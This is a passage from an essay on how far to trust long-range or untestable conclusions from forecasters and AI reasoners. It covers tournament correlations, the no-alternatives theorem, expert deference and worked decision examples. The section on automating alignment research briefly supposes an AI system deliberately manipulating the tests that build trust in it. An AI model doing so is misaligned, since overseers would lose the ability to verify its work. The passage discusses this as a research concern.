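The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

This doesn't show that short-range accuracy fails to predict long-range accuracy, because nobody knows the outcomes for 2100 and the institute could compare short-range accuracy only with beliefs about them. A correlation would have meant that better forecasters tended to see more danger, or less, than worse ones. If the better forecasters gathered close to the right answer while the worse ones scattered on both sides of it, the correlation could be zero even though the better forecasters were much more reliable.

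The summary does not report the study's statistical power, but a reader can estimate it. With n people, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 2.8/√n. That is 0.22 for 169 people, or 0.31 if only 80 answered a question. The study would therefore probably have detected a strong link between measured accuracy and beliefs, but it would usually have missed a correlation of 0.1.

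The study had less power to detect a link with real skill, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in the scores and luck for the rest, the observed correlation will be half the true one. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as 0.2, and the study would have missed it about a quarter of the time even if all 169 people had answered every question.

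*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) found in simulated contests that even 100 questions are not enough to show reliably who is more accurate. Suppose, for example, that every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 0.25, where lower is better. A careless one says 30% or 70% at random and scores 0.29 on average. On 100 questions, the careless forecaster has about a 2% chance of beating the perfect one. On 38 questions the chance is about 13%, so if a hundred careless forecasters enter the shorter contest, around 13 of them will finish ahead of the perfect one.

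*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about digital minds (computer systems that might have experiences), found something similar with a different measure of skill. It scored participants on how well they predicted the answers of others in their group, much as reciprocal scoring does. Of about 50 correlations between that score and their other answers, four were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the score tells a judge little about whose forecasts to prefer.

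### Historical forecasts too vague to score

Long-range accuracy is hard to measure, even from old predictions whose dates have passed. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reviewed such predictions to learn how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In many cases, nobody could say whether the prediction had come true.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." The forecaster gave dates but no standard of reliability. A 1983 forecast was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000, but it left "large" and "significant" undefined. A judge can still score a vague prediction if all reasonable readings of it turned out true or all turned out false.

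Keeping only the predictions that were plainly right or plainly wrong introduces a bias. It leaves out those that came close, so the share of correct predictions among those kept may differ from the share among all the predictions. These two examples also don't include probabilities, so their outcomes couldn't be used to measure calibration.

Rewriting an old prediction in precise terms doesn't solve the problem, because the person rewriting it knows what happened, and an admirer of the forecaster can choose the reading that came true. Open Philanthropy notes that turning a vague expectation into a precise forecast often takes substantial skill and effort. The forecaster has to make that effort at the start, as Tetlock did in 1988 by requiring a declaration and a test explosion.

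### AI systems and longer horizons

AI forecasters are too new to have long records of live forecasts. ForecastBench has collected forecasts only since 2024, so a judge cannot yet use it to measure accuracy even five years ahead. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute explained that ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new model, because accuracy on very short-run questions doesn't always indicate forecasting ability. Over a week or two most prices and statistics barely move, so a model can do well by repeating the latest figure.

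Zhang and Stadie found that a model's accuracy tends to decline after its training cutoff. This is indirect evidence over somewhat longer periods, because for a model that gets no newer information, the time since the cutoff works much like a forecasting horizon. But the later questions may also have been harder, and the comparison covers months rather than decades.

Models trained only on old text could be used to test long-range forecasts without waiting decades for the outcomes. A researcher could ask a model whose training text ends in 1930 for the chances of events by 1935, 1940 and 1955, and score all the answers the same day. The talkie team took a first step by measuring how unlikely later events were under the model, though that measure is not a Brier score.

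A proper test would use questions that people asked at the time, such as those in 1930 newspapers about the decade ahead. Otherwise, the choice of questions would reveal what later proved important. Even then, the result would describe only a weak model in one period of history. The test would be most useful for comparing several models of different quality, to see whether those that forecast better at five years also forecast better at 25.

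### What a one-year record supports

Neither project tracked the same forecasters on both questions that settle within a year and questions that take decades. Tetlock's shortest horizon was five years, and the tournament has no long-range outcomes to score. Someone judging a reasoner with only a one-year record therefore has to extrapolate further than either group of researchers did.

A short-range record is most useful when the long-range claim concerns the same subject and the same causes. If a reasoner has clearly beaten other forecasters on nuclear programmes this year, its forecast of which countries will have the bomb in 25 years deserves more weight than theirs. The judge should still expect its lead to shrink over the longer range unless the causes are unusually stable. For forecasts about borders, the Brier score was about a third better than the hindsight baseline at five years,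 but only about an eighth better at 25.

A general record across many subjects supports much less. The superforecasters had excellent general records and still gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. Correctly predicting this winter's flu figures would suggest that a reasoner understands respiratory infections. But whether colds are halved by 2040 depends mainly on products that nobody sells yet, and a one-year record contains almost no information about those.

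A judge can at least measure how the reasoner's lead over a simple baseline changes as its forecasts lengthen from one month to twelve. If a large lead disappears by twelve months, there is no reason to expect it to return at fourteen years. A steady lead is a mildly good sign. The judge can also ask for the yearly risks behind a long-range forecast and check whether they compound to the forecast total, which would expose a reasoner that had simply repeated its one-year answer.

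Averaging several forecasters is probably safer than trying to find the best one. In the 25-year study, averaging helped most at the longest horizon. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Both results come from human forecasters. AI systems often make the same errors as one another, so averaging them should help less.

More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. The institute can then compare the same people's accuracy on forecasts of about three years and of eight years.

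## Conclusions that no outcome will ever settle

Judges will eventually be able to check a forecast for 2100 against what happens, but some conclusions will never have an outcome to check. How much a reasoner's track record helps in judging those conclusions depends on why the outcome is missing.

### Why the outcome is missing

No outcome can settle a claim about what would have happened if people had chosen differently, because they made only one of the choices. Suppose researchers give a nasal spray to 1,000 people chosen at random and a dummy spray to another 1,000, and 20% of the first group and 30% of the second catch a cold. A judge can check whether a reasoner correctly predicted the ten-point difference. But if Maria used the spray and stayed well, no trial can show whether she would have caught a cold without it. The results imply only that the spray prevented colds in 10% to 30%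 of people. If it prevented them in 30%, it must also have caused colds in another 20%. A good record on experiments supports a reasoner's claims about averages, and its claims about Maria only through those averages. Nobody can assign election results at random, so a judge usually cannot learn even the average effect of an election.

Moral and philosophical claims often rest partly on facts. A reasoner might argue that eating fish is wrong because fish feel pain and it is wrong to cause pain for pleasure. A judge can score its predictions about how injured fish respond to painkillers and check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But two reasoners with identical records on every factual question could still disagree about whether causing pain for pleasure is wrong.

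The outcome of a single event with a middling probability doesn't settle what that probability was, as with the 7% for colds. If one reasoner gives a war a 40% chance and another gives it 60%, the outbreak of war multiplies the odds in favour of the second reasoner by only 1.5. Even a long, well-calibrated record can't show that 40% was right for this war. If half of the events given 40% really had a 10% chance and half had 70%, the reasoner would look perfectly calibrated although every one of those forecasts was 30 points off.

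We can never observe some events, such as those in regions of the universe so distant that their light will never reach us. A judge can test a reasoner's conclusions about nearby regions and argue, as Galileo did, that the same method works further out, but nobody will ever be able to check its conclusions about the distant ones. The philosopher Richard Dawid writes in a letter to the journal Inference that some important hypotheses in physics have implications that seem largely untestable even in principle.

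### Dawid's case for support without a direct test

Dawid's main example is string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and would unite gravity with the other forces. Its characteristic effects are far beyond the reach of present experiments, yet many of its experts trust it. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that three observations can give such trust a rational basis:

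- Scientists have searched hard for alternatives to the theory and found none.
- The theory turned out to explain things that its inventors weren't trying to explain.
- Earlier theories in the same field that met similar conditions usually succeeded once scientists could test them.

If very few theories can account for the data, each of these is more likely, and scientists are more likely to have found the right theory. The link is least obvious for unexpected explanations, where a theory built for one problem also solves another. But if only two possible theories cover 20 problems, they must solve an average of at least ten each. With 200 possible theories, there is no particular reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve another.

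Dawid accepts that none of the three observations is enough alone. Scientists may have found no alternatives because they weren't clever enough. Past successes may not carry over to a new theory, and unexpected explanations may reflect a connection between the problems that has nothing to do with the theory. The observations are stronger together. A lack of cleverness can't explain why earlier theories kept succeeding, so a good record in the field favours the explanation that there are few alternatives. Dawid thinks string theory needs all three, because it is much harder and less well understood than its predecessors. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) applies his account to the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, and requires at least two of the three.

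His best example of success is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Physicists trusted it for decades because they could find no alternative, and in 2012 they discovered the Higgs particle. They trusted the general mechanism rather than any detailed version of it, because they knew of several versions and had no strong reason to prefer one.

Dawid doesn't claim that such arguments can be conclusive, and says they never have been in any field. He argues only that they can support a theory's viability, by which he means that its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within a given range, such as up to a certain energy. His account therefore helps with theories whose tests are far off, but it doesn't directly support claims about regions nobody can ever observe, because no possible data bear on those claims.

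### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failing to find an alternative can raise a theory's probability. They call a theory empirically adequate if it is consistent with all past and future observations. An alternative has to fit the existing data, solve the problem in a different way and make different predictions, so changing the value of one constant doesn't create a new theory. The theorem has five conditions:

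1. For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failure to find one would give no further information about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is for the scientists working on it.
3. More alternatives never make failure more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
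5. The judge considers at least two numbers of alternatives possible, where the larger number makes both failure and the theory's adequacy less likely.

Write yₖ for the judge's probability that there are k alternatives, tₖ for the chance that the theory is adequate in that case, and fₖ for the chance that scientists find no alternative, averaged over easy and hard problems. With T for "the theory is adequate" and F for "nobody has found an alternative", the proof reduces to:

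P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = Σ yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ), over all pairs with i < k

The third and fourth conditions ensure that neither bracket is ever negative. The fifth ensures that at least one product is positive, so F raises the probability of T. This holds even if the judge thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain that there are.

The theorem guarantees that finding no alternatives to a theory raises its probability, but not that it raises it by much. Suppose a theory has either no alternatives, in which case it is certainly adequate, or nine, in which case it has a 10% chance of being adequate. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are nine alternatives, scientists miss them all 20% of the time on an easy problem and 90% of the time on a hard one. The table shows what a judge should believe before and after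 learning that scientists have found none.

| Starting chance of no alternatives | Theory is adequate | Problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% → 89% | 50% → 54% |
| 50% | 55% → 68% | 50% → 61% |
| 1% | 10.9% → 11.6% | 50% → 81% |

The sceptic in the last row learns mainly that the problem is hard, a possibility Dawid and colleagues acknowledge. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (Menon, 2018) concludes that the theorem is too weak for Dawid's purpose because it can't guarantee more than a negligible increase in confidence. *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (Dawid, 2021) replies that the starting beliefs needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful research field. Those beliefs are nearer the table's top row, where the judge is already 82% confident before hearing about the search. So most of the support comes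 from the field's record and depends on whether that record transfers to the new theory.

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who didn't already accept that a theory can gain support without direct tests. The second condition also looks doubtful, since having few solutions may make a problem harder. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, addresses this condition with a more general version of the theorem.

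Dawid and colleagues think the argument could in principle work in philosophy, where people often defend a theory as the only consistent answer. But philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests, so nobody can measure how strong the argument is there. A judge of an alien's moral theory wouldn't know which row of the table to start from.

### Objections from physics

The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) points out that supporters of each theory call it "the only game in town". Each group is right under its own assumptions, but those assumptions may be false. A reasoner that reports finding no alternatives should therefore also list its assumptions.

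Rovelli adds that string theorists made predictions that failed, including new particles that the Large Hadron Collider didn't find. By Dawid's own Bayesian reasoning, such failures should lower confidence in the theory. Yet Joe Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5%. The failed predictions are a good objection to Polchinski's figure, but not to the theorem, which concerns only one piece of evidence among many.

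People who argue from past success can also credit the wrong idea. Many physicists distrust theories whose constants need very precise adjustment to fit the facts, a preference they call naturalness. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) accepts that naturalness has a track record of success, but argues that this record supports only a version of it that was already well grounded, not the version in dispute. This is the generality problem described earlier, applied to theories rather than a reasoner's claims.

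### Alternatives that nobody had conceived

Kyle Stanford's objection, mentioned earlier in connection with Le Verrier, applies more generally. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted, so today's scientists are probably missing some too. If so, it is reasonable, for most fundamental theories, to start with a low probability that no alternative exists. Stanford has also argued that the problem is getting worse, because scientific institutions increasingly reward cautious theorising.

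Dellsén replies in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the danger varies with social and historical facts, such as how scientists organise their work and how long a theory has been around. If a large community has tried for a century to replace a theory and failed, that is better evidence than a few years' work by its inventors. *Small-r realism* (2026) objects to using past failures to dismiss present theories without examining their evidence. A 20-year-old American can expect to live about another 20,319 days, and if they conclude every morning that today won't be their last, they will be wrong only once. Similarly, a few well-supported theories will fail, but that doesn't make it unreasonable to trust the rest.

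*Small-r realism* nevertheless classifies every theory of quantum gravity as speculative. Stanford's objection matters most for theories with weak direct evidence, which are the theories Dawid's arguments are meant to support.

### A reasoner that searches more widely

An AI system or an alien might consider many theories that would never occur to a person. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that scientists have explored only a small region of the possibilities, even during scientific revolutions. Physicists gave up determinism in quantum mechanics but kept differential equations, and they gave up absolute space and time in relativity but kept the calculus of smooth spaces. If a wider search finds good alternatives to accepted theories, Stanford will have been right about those theories.

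If a wider search finds nothing, his objection is weaker. Suppose the reasoner in the earlier example would miss all nine alternatives only 5% of the time. If it found none, the theory's probability would rise from 55% to 96% for the judge who began at even odds, and from 11% to 25% for the sceptic. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky also propose using machine learning to search for alternative theories, and argue that this would strengthen the case for believing scientific theories.

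These figures assume that the judge knows how good the search was. Physicists can check any alternative a reasoner finds against the data, but a report that it found none gives them nothing to check. A model trained on human writing may also have inherited human habits of thought, and an alien will have blind spots of its own.

The judge can test the reasoner's search for alternatives on problems where people already know several and the reasoner doesn't. The judge can also estimate how many alternatives are still missing, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If people find six alternatives and the reasoner independently finds ten, and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 10 / 5 = 12. Together they have found eleven, so about one is missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy alternatives.

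The search can also be systematic. *Conventionalism in general relativity?* (2026) suggests taking a proof that severely restricts the alternatives to general relativity and rejecting its assumptions one at a time to see which alternatives each rejection allows. That would partly answer Rovelli, since the judge could see which assumptions the reasoner had questioned and which it hadn't.

### Judging the work or the worker

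When no outcome will ever settle a conclusion, a judge can examine the conclusion itself or the process that produced it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this choice for research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend, which he thinks AI systems may soon have to do. If a group writes a textbook on string theory, for example, you can evaluate the output by reading the book and trying to follow it, or evaluate the process by looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review.

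Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unable to invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

Carlsmith is most worried about what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and thinking about the distant future. Experiments and mathematics can't settle it in time, so people can only think and argue, and their persistent disagreements suggest that they aren't very good at judging it. His proposal is to have AI systems do a great deal of research that people can check, and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. He suggests several tests of those methods:

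- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those readers catch them.
- Build a simulated society and have the system predict its future. The judge can also rerun the simulation under a different policy, which supplies the outcome that real history lacks.

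He suggests extending trust to the process in stages, much as the microscopists did, by training a system on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check. This wouldn't work if the system deliberately manipulated the tests.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic about such plans in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that the research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Even AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone could then produce errors that nobody detects, and a convincing safety assessment could be catastrophically wrong. Testing readers with planted mistakes doesn't remove this danger. If readers catch 19 of 20, the judge learns how well they catch mistakes that somebody knew how to plant, but not whether they would catch a mistake that everyone makes.

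In the LessWrong comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agrees that ordinary science also requires conceptual thinking, so companies will have a commercial reason to make AI systems good at it. This is encouraging, but philosophers mostly can't test their conclusions the way scientists can. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. A judge could therefore track how often a reasoner's arguments are good, but not how often its philosophical conclusions are true.

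### Splitting a claim into parts

A judge can often reduce the part of a claim that has to be taken on trust. Suppose a reasoner concludes that $500 million spent on preventing colds will do more good than the same sum spent on mosquito nets against malaria. With invented figures, its argument might rest on these parts:

| Part | Reasoner's figure | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the programme succeeds | 10% | The outcome, scored together with many similar forecasts |
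| Colds prevented each year if it succeeds | 900 million | Trials and health surveys |
| Years by which the money brings success forward | 5 | Nothing, because nobody will see what happens without it |
| Cost of saving a child's life with nets | $5,000 | Randomised trials and spending records |

The programme would prevent an expected 10% × 900 million × 5 = 450 million colds, while nets would save 100,000 lives. That is 4,500 colds for each life. If a cold lasts a week and a saved child lives another 60 years, or about 3,120 weeks, the conclusion holds only if a week with a cold is at least 69% as bad as losing a week of life.

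The judge can score the reasoner on three of the four figures as results come in. The fourth, the five years, remains untested, as does the moral comparison between colds and deaths. If the money brought success forward by 25 years instead of five, the threshold would fall from 69% to 14%. Many people would reject the comparison at once at 69% but hesitate at 14%, so the argument depends largely on a number that no track record can check.

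The list of parts may also be incomplete. This one leaves out flu and pandemics, which would favour the programme. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) faces a similar problem in estimating whether AI systems are conscious. It averages the verdicts of different views of consciousness, weighted by plausibility, and warns that its list of views isn't exhaustive. One option it discusses is to reserve some probability for an unknown theory. If the listed views gave an average of 10% and a judge reserved 20% for views that nobody has thought of, the answer could be from 8% to 28%.

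## Decide how far to rely on an untested conclusion

Suppose a reasoner gives a 95% chance that a new nasal spray prevents most colds. A company could build a factory for the spray before anyone has tested it on many people. The company would gain $10 million if the claim is true and lose $50 million if it is false.

The company is the judge here. Its own estimate was 20%. The reasoner's earlier 95% claims came true about 95% of the time, but they concerned other subjects, and the company thinks it 70% likely that this reliability transfers to sprays. If it doesn't, the company treats the answer as carrying no information and keeps its own 20%. The chance that the claim is true is then:

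0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5%

If p is the chance that the claim is true, the factory breaks even when the expected gain, 10p, equals the expected loss, 50(1 − p). That happens when p is 50/60, or about 83.3%. At 72.5%, the company would lose $6.5 million on average, so it shouldn't build yet.

| Chance that reliability transfers | Chance that the claim is true | Average result of building |
|---|---|---|
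| 0% | 20% | −$38 million |
| 50% | 57.5% | −$15.5 million |
| 70% | 72.5% | −$6.5 million |
| 84.4% | 83.3% | $0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | +$2.5 million |
| 100% | 95% | +$7 million |

Transfer would have to be about 84% likely before building made sense. The company's own estimate matters less, because raising it from 20% to 30% adds three points to the result, while raising the chance of transfer by ten points adds 7.5. The result cannot exceed the reasoner's own 95%, however much the company trusts the reasoner. If a failed factory would cost $200 million, the company would need a result of at least 95.2%, so it could never justify building the factory on this answer alone.

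Treating transfer as all or nothing is a simplification. The company might think there is a 50% chance that the reasoner is as good on sprays as elsewhere, a 30% chance that only 60% of its confident claims about sprays are true, and a 20% chance that its answers about sprays are worthless. Together, these estimates give a 69.5% chance that the conclusion is true, which leads to the same decision.

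### Try it on a small scale first

The company could instead pay $1 million for a small trial, which it can stop at any time. Suppose 90% of sprays that work would pass the trial, and 20% of sprays that don't work would also pass. Of 1,000 sprays backed by claims like this one, 725 would work and 275 would not. About 653 of the sprays that work would pass, along with 55 of those that don't, so a spray that passed would have a 92% chance of working.

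That is enough to justify the factory. If the company builds only after a pass, it gains an average of $2.8 million after paying for the trial. But the plan would lose money if more than about 40% of useless sprays could pass.

The trial is also evidence about the reasoner. The chance that its reliability transfers to sprays would rise from 70% to 86% after a pass and fall to 32% after a failure. After a pass, the company could just about justify building on the reasoner's next 95% claim about a spray without a trial, if the company's own estimate was again 20%. But it would be relying on a single result, and another trial would still cost only $1 million.

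A trial is less useful when the harm takes decades to appear or when the action can't be tried on a small scale. If waiting is expensive, the judge has to include that cost. If the delay reduced the average gain by more than $2.8 million, the trial would not be worth running, but building without it would still be a bad bet.

### When to adopt an expert's probability

The calculation assumes that the company should replace its own 20% with the reasoner's 95% if the reasoner's reliability transfers. Philosophers call this deference. By Elga's definition in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), someone is an expert for you if you would adopt their probability, whatever it turned out to be. If you regard a weather forecaster as an expert and she gives a 60% chance of rain, you also give 60%.

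There is a simple argument for deferring. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your mistakes are independent of each other. When you disagree, the expert is right 79% of the time. You could do better than the expert only if you had some way to pick out the other 21%.

Deferring to someone means trusting both their information and their judgement. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Ned Hall, 2004) separates the two. A database expert deserves trust for knowing more than you, and an analyst expert for being better at working out what the evidence shows. An AI system that has read 212 sources probably knows more than most judges, but it may be a poor analyst. A judge can test its analysis separately by giving the same documents to the system and to skilled people.

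Sometimes you know something your adviser doesn't. In one of Elga's examples, you have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. You should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if they knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a guru. With an AI system, you can often supply the missing fact and ask again. If the fact is secret, you can ask a hypothetical question instead, though AI systems have been worse at answering those.

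If neither is possible, the judge can treat the reasoner's answer as evidence and combine it with their own. Suppose the reasoner was well calibrated and half the claims in its record were true. It then gave 95% answers 19 times as often for true claims as for false ones. If the company's 20% comes from separate information, such as a confidential laboratory result, the company multiplies its odds of 1 to 4 by 19. This gives 19 to 4, or 83%, even if the reasoner's record is certain to transfer to this claim. But if the reasoner had already taken the laboratory result into account, this calculation would count that result twice, and the company should use 95%.

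Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, doubts that real people can treat every report as evidence in this way. If your weather app gives a 30% chance of a hurricane in London, you can't apply Bayes' rule without knowing how likely the app was to show exactly 30% if a hurricane was coming and if it wasn't. Almost nobody has an opinion on that. Roussos suggests adopting the 30% and adjusting related beliefs to fit. For example, if you adopt a 60% chance of rain, and your chance of being late is 30% if it rains and 10% if it doesn't, your overall chance of being late becomes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%.

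This is reasonable if the expert is well calibrated. Roussos argues that it can also be reasonable with an imperfect expert, because you seldom know which way the expert errs and will usually still do better than with your own guess. It also helps when you had no prior opinion, as might happen if an alien's conclusion used a concept new to you. In the factory example, a company with no estimate of its own could only say that the chance was between 66.5% and 96.5%. That range includes the break-even point, so the company would need the trial.

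Roussos concludes that deference can't resolve disagreement between experts. You can't adopt two different probabilities at once, and if you adopt one after the other, you end up with whichever you heard last. You have to average the two, choose between them or go back to treating both as evidence.

Adopting all of an expert's opinions can lead to a contradiction if the expert doubts their own expertise. Suppose Bob is the best available expert but is only 80% sure that he is. If you take it as certain that Bob is the best expert and adopt all his opinions, you must also be only 80% sure that he is. *Deference done better* avoids this contradiction by defining deference as preferring to make any decision using someone else's opinions instead of your own.

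If the company acted on the reasoner's 95% estimate, it would build the factory and, by the company's own calculation, lose $6.5 million on average. So it shouldn't leave that decision to the reasoner. But it could sensibly follow the reasoner in a bet that wins or loses the same amount, since a 72.5% chance of being right is well above half.

People who act on behalf of others may also have to explain why they trusted an expert. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than add to them. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues that only a weaker deference is appropriate in court, or in any other setting where reliance on experts can be publicly justified. A health minister who approved a spray because an AI system recommended it should therefore be able to present the system's track record and explain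 why that record applies to sprays.

### Conclusions that seem absurd

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. You should believe your weather forecaster when they are confident of snow tomorrow, but if they are confident that it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that something is wrong with them.

Suppose a judge is 99% sure that a forecasting system is working properly, and the system then predicts a rain of eggplants. A working system would predict this only if it was going to happen, which has perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance, while a faulty one might predict it one time in a million. The prediction is then 1,000 times as likely from a faulty system, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this system is working falls from 99% to 9%.

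Much of the value of an unusual reasoner lies in conclusions that a person would reject. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. KataGo, another Go program, did blunder when it let a ring of its stones die. Both programs were stronger than the people watching, whose sense that a move was absurd was wrong in the first case and right in the second.

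Elga offers a way to decide how much weight to give an untested conclusion. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. The first friend should still trust the $28, because before doing the sum, that friend would have said, "If we disagree and my friend's answer looks insane to me, I'm probably the one who is right." But if many such disagreements had ended with each friend conceding about half the time, the first friend should trust neither answer.

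A judge can mark each of an AI system's conclusions that seems absurd when it arrives, then later count how many proved true. If 3 out of 12 did, the judge can start with a 25% estimate that the next one is true. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 57%, but even 5% is too high to dismiss such claims without checking them.

The judge should not count a conclusion as a mistake just because it seemed absurd. Elga imagines that you and someone else are equally good at judging which horse won a race, but often disagree. If you assumed each time that you were probably right, you would gradually become convinced that you were the better judge, without learning any of the results. Someone who rejects an AI system's unwelcome forecasts and then remembers them as errors does the same thing.

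This method is hard to apply to moral and political conclusions. In another of Elga's examples, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many related questions, such as whether people have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too, so she has little reason to trust Beth on abortion. If Ann sets aside all the questions they disagree about, she has no basis for assessing Beth. One danger is that people will trust only advisers who already agree with them. An AI system's record on factual questions gives the judge a neutral starting point, but only for the factual part of the disagreement.

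### The treaty forecasts

Scott Alexander faced this problem in Astral Codex Ten when he asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

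He set the forecasts aside. He argued that AI forecasters have proved themselves on questions such as who will win the next election, but that there is less evidence about how they do on long-term, society-wide or very strange events. He added that AI specialists had previously beaten superforecasters at predicting AI progress. But he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his own views, after complaining that other people would ignore them.

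Alexander makes a good case for giving these forecasts less weight than an election forecast. No two countries have signed such a treaty, so there is no direct base rate. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, which also shows that a low probability from a forecaster with an excellent record can be badly wrong.

The case against Alexander seems stronger. That miss concerned what AI systems would be able to do, whereas much of the treaty question is whether two rival governments will reach an agreement and let each other check compliance. This is much closer to the geopolitical questions on which forecasters have been tested. A forecast of 1% is also not absurd for an unprecedented treaty, so the number alone is no reason to suspect a fault. And Alexander probably would not have set aside a forecast of 60%. He could have kept the answers from affecting his trust in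 the systems by writing down how far he trusted them on such questions before he saw the forecasts.

Even if the forecasts are outside the tested range, they should still get some weight, though less. Alexander doesn't give his own estimate, but suppose it was 15%. If he thought there was only a 30% chance that the systems' reliability carried over to these forecasts, their average forecast of 1.6% should have lowered his estimate to 11%. If he thought the chance was 70%, it should have lowered his estimate to about 6%.

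He could also have accepted the forecasts and kept campaigning. Whether the campaign was worthwhile depended on how much it raised the chance of a treaty, which neither system estimated. If it raised the chance from 1% to 1.5%, it would be worthwhile as long as a treaty was worth more than 200 times the campaign's cost.

### Forecasting accuracy as a licence for opinions

Companies mostly train their AI systems not to give opinions on controversial subjects. In the same post, Alexander suggests forecasting as the "opinion layer" of AI, so that systems could hold views without simply adopting those of their makers, a government or an angry public. People could certify the method of reasoning that made the best predictions on a benchmark, then let the AI apply it to disputed questions.

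He wants an AI to describe what the country might look like under each candidate, perhaps a recession under one and a boom under the other, and to discuss with the voter which they would prefer, but not to tell them how to vote. If someone asked whether to marry their partner, the AI might read the couple's messages and give an 85% chance of divorce within five years. Once the AI has supplied the probabilities, the person decides what matters to them, much as the company supplied the gains and losses from its factory.

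Anyone can check an AI's forecasting record. A company can claim that its AI is wise or impartial, but it can't easily fake a good score for predicting events that haven't happened yet. If different companies' AIs still disagreed, perhaps because a government had biased one of them, Alexander would let them bet against each other in prediction markets. People could then trust the AI that won the others' money, or just use the market price.

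An AI with a good average score could still be biased on the subjects people care about most. Suppose an AI is perfectly calibrated except on one political question in every 200, where it shifts its probability by 20 points to favour one party. This worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04 on those questions, but by only 0.0002 on average. That is a fiftieth of the gap between reasoners B and D, which took about 350 claims to detect. A licence should therefore cover only subjects with enough settled questions to score separately.

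Forecasts about the losing candidate would never be scored. The marriage forecasts can be scored only for couples who marry. If most couples who hear "85%" break up, those who marry anyway may be unusually committed, and the AI could look too pessimistic even if its original forecasts were right. Choosing what to forecast is also partly a matter of opinion, since a voter who hears only about the economy may vote differently from one who also hears about civil liberties.

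Better forecasters might also settle fewer arguments than people expect. In a follow-up post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander roughly estimates that if one of today's prediction markets gave 50% to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. He would find that improvement exciting, but it would change a decision only when the choice was already close.

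The same post has a good example of limited reliance. Alexander asked an AI system to repeat a 2010 study of sports betting with modern data, and it reported almost the same results. He couldn't follow its reasoning, so he put the finding in a footnote and told readers he couldn't vouch for it. He also passes on a reviewer's suggestion that AI companies already make strategic decisions on the advice of unreleased models. The reviewer had little inside information, but if the suggestion is true, outsiders have no track record to judge that advice by.

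### When to rely less

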